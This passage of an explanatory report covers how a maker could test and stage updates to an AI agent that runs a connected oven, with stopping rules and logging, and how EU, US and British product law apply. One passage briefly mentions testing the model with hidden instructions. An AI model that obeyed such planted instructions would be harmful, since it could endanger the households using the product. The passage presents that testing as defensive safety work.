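| Camera software | Every entry that relies on "empty" | 100 household objects, with a clean and a greasy lens |
| Firmware | Relay, door switch and lost connection; every rule in the firmware | All tests that measure current; every fault ever repaired |
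| New command or device | Control structure; a new row of unsafe actions | New command in every state of the oven |
| Memory | Same as for the cloud model | Same tests, after several hundred ordinary dinners |

Repeating the test for every old fault catches updates that bring one back. This is tedious, but software can run most of the tests overnight. The team should also test the exact combination it will release, because two changes that each passed alone, such as a new model and a new camera report, can fail together.

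### Replacing the oven's model

Suppose the maker has sold 100,000 ovens when the supplier announces that it will retire the current model in 60 days (all figures here are illustrative). The team first confirms that the new model has the same three commands and no memory. The fuse, button and firmware are unchanged, so their earlier tests still count. It is still worth quickly checking once that the element draws no current when the button is not pressed, because somebody may be wrong about what has changed.

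The team has to rerun the tests that depend on the model. It sends the new model the 500 messages about dinner, the hidden instructions, and several hundred recipes in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and all of these tests go well. But in 9 of 300 requests involving chicken, the new model ends the heating before the meat is safe to eat, which the old model did once. The team changes the firmware to continue the meat programme until a probe thermometer reaches a safe temperature, or until a time limit passes and an alarm sounds. Because the firmware has changed, the team has to repeat the firmware tests too.

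The maker then releases the new model to 1,000 ovens, chosen at random because volunteers are likely to be unusually attentive. It tells the households and lets them decline. If each oven gets two remote starts a week, there will be 4,000 starts in two weeks. If none of them leads to a dangerous event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous events is below about 0.075% of starts. The whole fleet has 200,000 starts a week, so a rate at that limit would still mean about 150 dangerous events a week.

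So a fortnight without a fire proves little about the fire risk. Refused commands are more informative because there are many more of them. If the firmware used to refuse 2% of remote starts because the rack was not empty, the team would expect about 80 refusals in 4,000 starts. Chance would rarely add more than about 20. If the team gets 160, the new model is trying to heat an occupied oven about twice as often, and only the firmware is stopping it. The team can discover this before there is a fire, but only if the oven records the commands it refuses.

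The release can then go to 10,000 ovens and finally to all of them. Going back to the old model may be impossible once the supplier has retired it. The maker therefore needs a version of the app that works without any agent, and has to test that version too.

#### Logs and stopping rules

After a fire, an investigator needs to know which versions of the model and firmware were running, what text the agent had read, which command it sent, what the camera reported and when somebody last pressed the button. The clocks in the oven and on the server have to agree to within a second or so, or the investigator can't tell whether a report was 50 or 70 seconds old. A copy of the logs has to leave the house promptly, because the fire may destroy the oven. The logs contain family messages, so the maker should keep only the text that led to a command, encrypt it and delete it after a fixed time.

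The maker should also decide before release what will make it stop, and name the person who can order it. For the oven, four rules would cover most cases:

- If the element draws current with the button unpressed, block remote starts on every oven that day. The hardware has failed, whatever the model did.
- If refusals rise by half, halt the release.
- If a household reports a fire or a burn, halt the release, save the logs and begin the legal assessment.
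- If the cause is a part that no update can repair, such as a door switch that sticks, recall the ovens.

The second rule will sometimes stop a harmless release, perhaps because many people keep trays in the oven over Christmas, but checking is worth a week's delay.

### What European law requires

The applicable European law depends on the product. An oven with Wi-Fi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, whose safety requirements protect people, domestic animals and property. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific laws leave out. Under this regulation, makers must consider other products that people will foreseeably use with their own, outside interference that affects safety, and functions that learn or evolve. A maker that learns its product has killed or seriously harmed someone must notify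 the authorities without undue delay.

Machinery law covers mowers, motorised bed bases and probably household humanoids. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes ordinary household appliances covered by the electrical or radio rules, so it will not cover the oven or a robot vacuum cleaner.

The Machinery Regulation requires the maker's risk assessment to include hazards from foreseeable changes in a machine's "self-evolving behaviour". The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. Where software performs a safety function, data on its safety decisions must be kept for one year, and a log of later versions of the safety software for five years. A learned safety component with self-evolving behaviour also needs an outside assessment. It is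 less clear whether a model that the maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI with a safety function in machines. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers must assess risks now, on the basis of current technical standards, rather than wait for the new ones.

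The amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Convenience and automation do not count, so the oven's agent seems to fall outside this part of the definition. A second part covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, but the agent did not malfunction in the chopping-board fire. The product must also be of a type that requires outside assessment, so the oven's agent is even less likely to count as high-risk. Like the appliance standard, the definition gives the maker a reason to call the camera check a cooking aid instead of a safety function.

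The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including remote processing that the product needs and that the maker is responsible for. Servers like DJI's would therefore be part of the assessment. Under the Act's timetable, incident reporting starts on 11 September 2026 and most other duties on 11 December 2027. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years after sale.

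The new Product Liability Directive, which governs who pays when a defective product causes harm, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not negligence. A maker remains liable for defects that arise after sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker does not comply, so missing logs could weaken the maker's defence.

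### What American and British law requires

When Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) staff reviewed AI in consumer products in 2021, no American statute dealt with it specifically, but they concluded that products containing AI fall within the agency's authority. Participants at the agency's forum that year warned that a product that changes over time is hard to assess after an incident.

Section 15(b) of the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to report certain dangers, including a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury and an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. According to the CPSC, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. The duty to report doesn't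 depend on anyone having been hurt, so an oven maker that discovers a firmware fault that allows remote starts when the door switch is stuck should report it even if the fault has caused no fires.

The agency must generally keep such reports confidential unless the company agrees to disclosure or the case reaches a formal stage, such as a complaint or settlement. Other makers therefore learn little from near misses.

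The CPSC also has fewer people to read them. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* gives about 545 employees in fiscal 2024, and USAFacts counts 421 in May 2026, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the agency requested $135 million and 459 full-time posts for fiscal 2027. The agency spent $154 million in 2025.

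The Consumer Reports petition *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) describes the CPSC as smaller and slower than it was, with safety rules stalled or withdrawn. The CPSC points instead to a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, up 32% from the previous year. These accounts can both be true, because recalls deal with products already sold and rules deal with future products. For an oven run by an agent, which no existing rule clearly addresses, the stalled rules are probably the greater worry. In September, however, the commission regained its quorum, the number of members it needs to make formal decisions, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

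In Great Britain, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require producers to supply only safe products and to tell the authorities if they have supplied a dangerous one. Separate regulations cover electrical equipment and machinery. Since April 2024, makers of connected products have had to avoid shared default passwords, provide a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and state how long they will supply security updates. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers powers to update product law, including for software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs liability, but it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under the Act.

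Northern Ireland follows much of the EU's product law under arrangements that don't apply in Great Britain. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) treats the EU's amending regulation on AI as within the scope of those arrangements, so a maker may face different rules in Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

### When the maker changes only the model

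None of these laws exempts a change because it happens on a server, but they differ in what the change sets off.

| Law | Effect of changing only the model |
|---|---|
| EU radio and general product safety rules | Product must stay safe; a change that adds a new hazard may require a new assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A planned change needs to be covered by the maker's risk assessment; an unplanned one that adds risk may count as a substantial modification |
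| EU AI Act | Little for a convenience agent; for a high-risk system already on sale, a significant design change after August 2028 ends its exemption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker must keep its security assessment current; a change that affects compliance can count as a substantial modification |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker answers for defects that the new model introduces |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Duty to report if the change creates a reportable defect or risk |
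| British product safety law | General duties apply, though the legislators did not have model changes in mind |

The AI Act does not list which design changes are significant, but replacing the whole model inside a learned safety component would very likely count as one.

The duties usually fall on the oven's maker, even when another company supplies the model. Under the new liability directive, an injured person may be able to claim against the supplier too, if the model was a defective component. The two companies can agree by contract which of them finally bears the cost, but they can't take away the injured person's claim. The contract should also guarantee notice of changes to the model, a fixed version until the tests are finished, and access to logs.

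### When the owner connects another company's agent

If an owner links the oven to an independent agent through Home Assistant, no single company has put the combination on the market. European product safety and machinery law generally does not impose a manufacturer's duties on consumers who modify their own products for their own use. An owner who ignored clear warnings might still receive less compensation, or be liable to a neighbour for a fire under national law.

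The oven's maker also bears some responsibility. Both the General Product Safety Regulation and the new liability directive take account of other products that people will foreseeably connect. A maker that publishes an interface for outside software can hardly call an outside agent unforeseeable. Its position is much stronger if the firmware and the button treat all remote commands alike than if it relied on its own agent to be cautious. It would be harder to blame the maker for an agent that somebody connected by breaking the oven's access controls.

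In the EU, a company that sells an agent can be liable for defects in its own software. Free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds that software into a hub and sells the hub can be liable for defects in it. A household that downloads an open-source agent and installs it on an old laptop may have no agent maker to claim against.

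American law is less settled, because liability varies by state and courts differ on whether software is a product. The CPSC's authority clearly covers the oven and a physical hub, but it less clearly covers an agent that exists only as an online service, because the statute was written for articles sold to consumers.

The chopping-board fire would be a difficult case almost anywhere. The oven's maker could point out that the agent sent the command to preheat, and the agent's developer could reply that the oven accepted it and reported no food. Under the EU directive, the family would have to show that at least one of the products lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The family's best evidence would probably be a log showing that the oven accepted a remote start without anyone checking the rack.
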